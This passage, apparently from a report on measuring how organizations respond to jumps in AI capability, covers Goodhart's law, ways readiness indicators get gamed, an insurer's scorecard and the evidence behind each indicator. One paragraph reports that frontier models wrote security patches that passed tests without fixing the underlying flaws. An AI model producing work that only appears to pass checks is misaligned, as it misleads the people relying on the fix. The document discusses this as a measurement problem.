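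An insurer or a regulator could run such a study, but no single company could. Organizations probably vary enough to study, because Alspach found that their progress after Claude Mythos Preview had been very uneven.

### How targets spoil indicators

An indicator can stop predicting well once people are rewarded for their score on it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once somebody uses them to control what people do.

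*Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes Goodhart's remark and gives four mechanisms behind it, drawn from work by Manheim and Garrabrant. In the regressional form, the measure is an imperfect guide, so the firm with the best score was probably also lucky. In the extremal form, people push the measure beyond the range in which it worked. Firms that patch in 20 days may be safer than firms that take 60, but a firm that insists on patching within an hour may skip its tests. In the causal form, the measure and the goal are correlated, but neither causes the other. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) notes that changing the measure may then not affect the goal. In the adversarial form, people cheat to improve their scores.

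How much harm chasing a high score does depends on the errors in the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a score as M = G + ξ, where G is the true quality and ξ is the error. If the errors follow a bell curve, chasing a high score does little harm. If huge errors are more common than huge differences in quality, then among the top scorers, quality can tend to fall as the score rises. Suppose 200 firms report their halt times and five of them timed only the flip of the switch. Those five may well report the fastest times, so an auditor should check the best results first.

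Each of the four main indicators is easy to game, and each needs a second measure that gets worse when somebody does:

| Indicator | How to game it | Paired measure |
|---|---|---|
| Update cadence | Close findings without confirming them, or install the easy patches and leave the hard ones | Serious flaws that an independent scan finds open after 45 days |
| Red-team turnaround | Downgrade serious findings so that they need no fix | Serious flaws found in the 90 days after release, as rated by an outsider |
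| Policy revision latency | Publish a vague rule the same week | Share of a random sample of real work that follows the rule |
| Halt time | Find the switch first and record the decision just before pressing it | Time from the first alert to the system's last action, from its logs |

Some of this already happens, though not always with intent to deceive. *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 214 experts in which nearly half of large enterprises closed or shelved findings they had not verified, while their backlogs grew. Closing findings without verifying them makes a company's closing times look excellent.

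AI can produce the same result without anyone meaning to cheat. In 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious vulnerabilities (*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). Few of the patches fully worked. Many blocked only some routes of attack, or passed the tests without fixing the cause. Stronger models have come out since, but the remedy is still an independent retest.

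An organization's written policies can differ from its practice. In *Governance Readiness Gaps in Organizational AI Deployment*, dos Santos and Mosconi (2026) examined records that included 1,757 uses of AI by the US government and called what they found "governance theater". Checking practice is laborious but possible. *From caution to adoption* coded more than 3,300 course syllabi from one small university over five semesters and showed how teachers' rules on AI changed as the university's policy developed. A company could compare its own practice with its policy in the same way, using 30 files.

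Outside pressure may make symbolic compliance more likely. In the study of 2,386 hospitals, such pressure reduced the benefit of investing early. This is a reason to keep readiness figures out of managers' bonuses and to let an auditor choose at random which system to stop in the next drill.

### A scorecard for an insurer

Suppose the insurer with the claims agent also pays claims on the evidence of customers' photographs, and a new model can produce convincing pictures of damaged cars. The insurer takes 2 days to notice, 3 to assess the problem, 30 to decide on a response, and 5 to introduce and test a rule requiring a report from a garage. The rule takes effect on day 37, and a test with faked photographs confirms on day 40 that it works.

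| Measure | Latest result | Main uncertainty | Paired measure | Measure again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws open over 45 days | 9 on 300 systems | 12 systems were missing from the list | 3 of 60 updates failed | Monthly |
| Red-team turnaround | 20 days | One test | 1 serious flaw found in the next 90 days | At each new model version |
| Policy revision latency | 37 to 43 days | Some users had the model 6 days before its release | 27 of 30 claims files followed the rule | After each rule change |
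| Halt time | 60 minutes | One drill, with a new scenario; a real stop took 45 | 85 minutes from first alert to last payment in the real stop | Every six months |
| Response latency | 40 to 46 days | The same 6 days | Slowest stage: 30 days, to decide | After each jump |

#### The slowest stage

The stages take 2, 3, 30 and 5 days, and their average of 10 describes none of them well. Halving the three fast stages would save the insurer 1 + 1.5 + 2.5 = 5 days, while halving only the slow one would save 15.

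Judging a manager on the average improvement per stage can even reward the wrong choice. Halving the three fast stages gives an average improvement of 37.5% but saves only 5 days, while halving the slowest stage gives 12.5% and saves 15 days. The scorecard should therefore show the slowest stage beside any average. Here the slowest stage was the decision, which took 30 days because the committee meets once a month, and an emergency meeting would cost almost nothing.

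The slowest stage is often one where work waits for people. Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI Metric*, notes that VulnCheck considers human sorting of reports a "rate-limiting step" in fixing the flaws that Anthropic's models find. A faster scanner would only add to the reports waiting to be sorted.

#### No overall grade

An overall score would have the same fault as the average. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) instead requires an organization to meet the threshold on every indicator before it reaches a maturity level. In its simulations, organizations that followed the paper's own framework reached the second level in about a fifth of runs, and those under two simpler schemes never did. That is weak support for the framework, because the simpler schemes lacked features that the thresholds require, such as quick cancellation of an agent's credentials. But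 the rule itself makes sense, because patching quickly doesn't make up for an insurer's inability to stop its agent.

The insurer could set a minimum standard for each row and mark any row that misses it. If the limit for a decision is five days, the scorecard fails on that point, regardless of the results in the other rows.

#### Stating uncertainty

Each figure needs a statement of the kind of uncertainty that applies to it. The 30 files are a random sample, so the insurer can calculate an interval. A result of 27 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from 73% to 98%. If last quarter's result was 24 out of 30, the improvement could easily be chance.

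The patching figure has no sampling error, because the insurer counted every system on its list, but the list is missing 12 systems. Nine of the 300 listed systems have old flaws, which is 3%. If all 12 missing systems do too, the figure is 21 out of 312, or nearly 7%. The start date for policy revision latency is uncertain, so that entry should give a range. An interval can't be calculated from one drill, so that entry should just say "one drill".

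#### When to remeasure

Every figure should have an expiry date, because an insurer's own figures become outdated just as Moody's patching median did. Poireault cites an AISI estimate that downloadable models now trail the frontier in cyber capability by four to seven months, down from six to ten. In the year after a result is recorded, attackers may therefore gain free access to a model as capable as the best one available at the time.

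Some events should cancel a result before it expires. If the engineer who halted the agent in 60 minutes leaves, the insurer no longer knows how long it would take to halt the agent. The same is true after a change of supplier, a merger or a new model behind the agent.

### The evidence for each indicator

In the table below, "direct" means that researchers compared something recorded before an AI capability jump with how organizations responded to the jump. "Carried over" means that the evidence comes from another field or from ordinary incidents, and "absent" means that nobody has published a test. None of the four main indicators has direct evidence.

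| Indicator | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Update cadence, as median patching time | Carried over, unfavourable | Moody's found no clear link with cyber incidents across sectors |
| Update cadence, as serious flaws open over 45 days | Carried over | Sectors with more of them had more incidents, partly perhaps because of size |
| Red-team turnaround | Absent | Developers do not publish the dates of fixes and retests |
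| Policy revision latency | Absent | Three developers and about fifteen framework versions are too few |
| Halt time | Absent | Nobody has compared drill times with real stops across organizations |
| Regular rehearsals | Carried over | Marsh McLennan's clients that rehearsed had fewer serious cyber events |
| Time to detect | Carried over, weak | Countries that scored higher on early detection had fewer excess deaths in 2021 |
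| Spare capacity | Absent | Overloaded open-source maintainers are a telling case, but nobody measured their capacity beforehand |
| Questionnaires and maturity scores | Carried over, mixed | Pandemic studies disagree, and Kroll rated maturity after the incidents |
| Academic reputation (universities only) | Direct, for issuing a policy | Xiao and colleagues studied one jump and did not check whether the policies worked |
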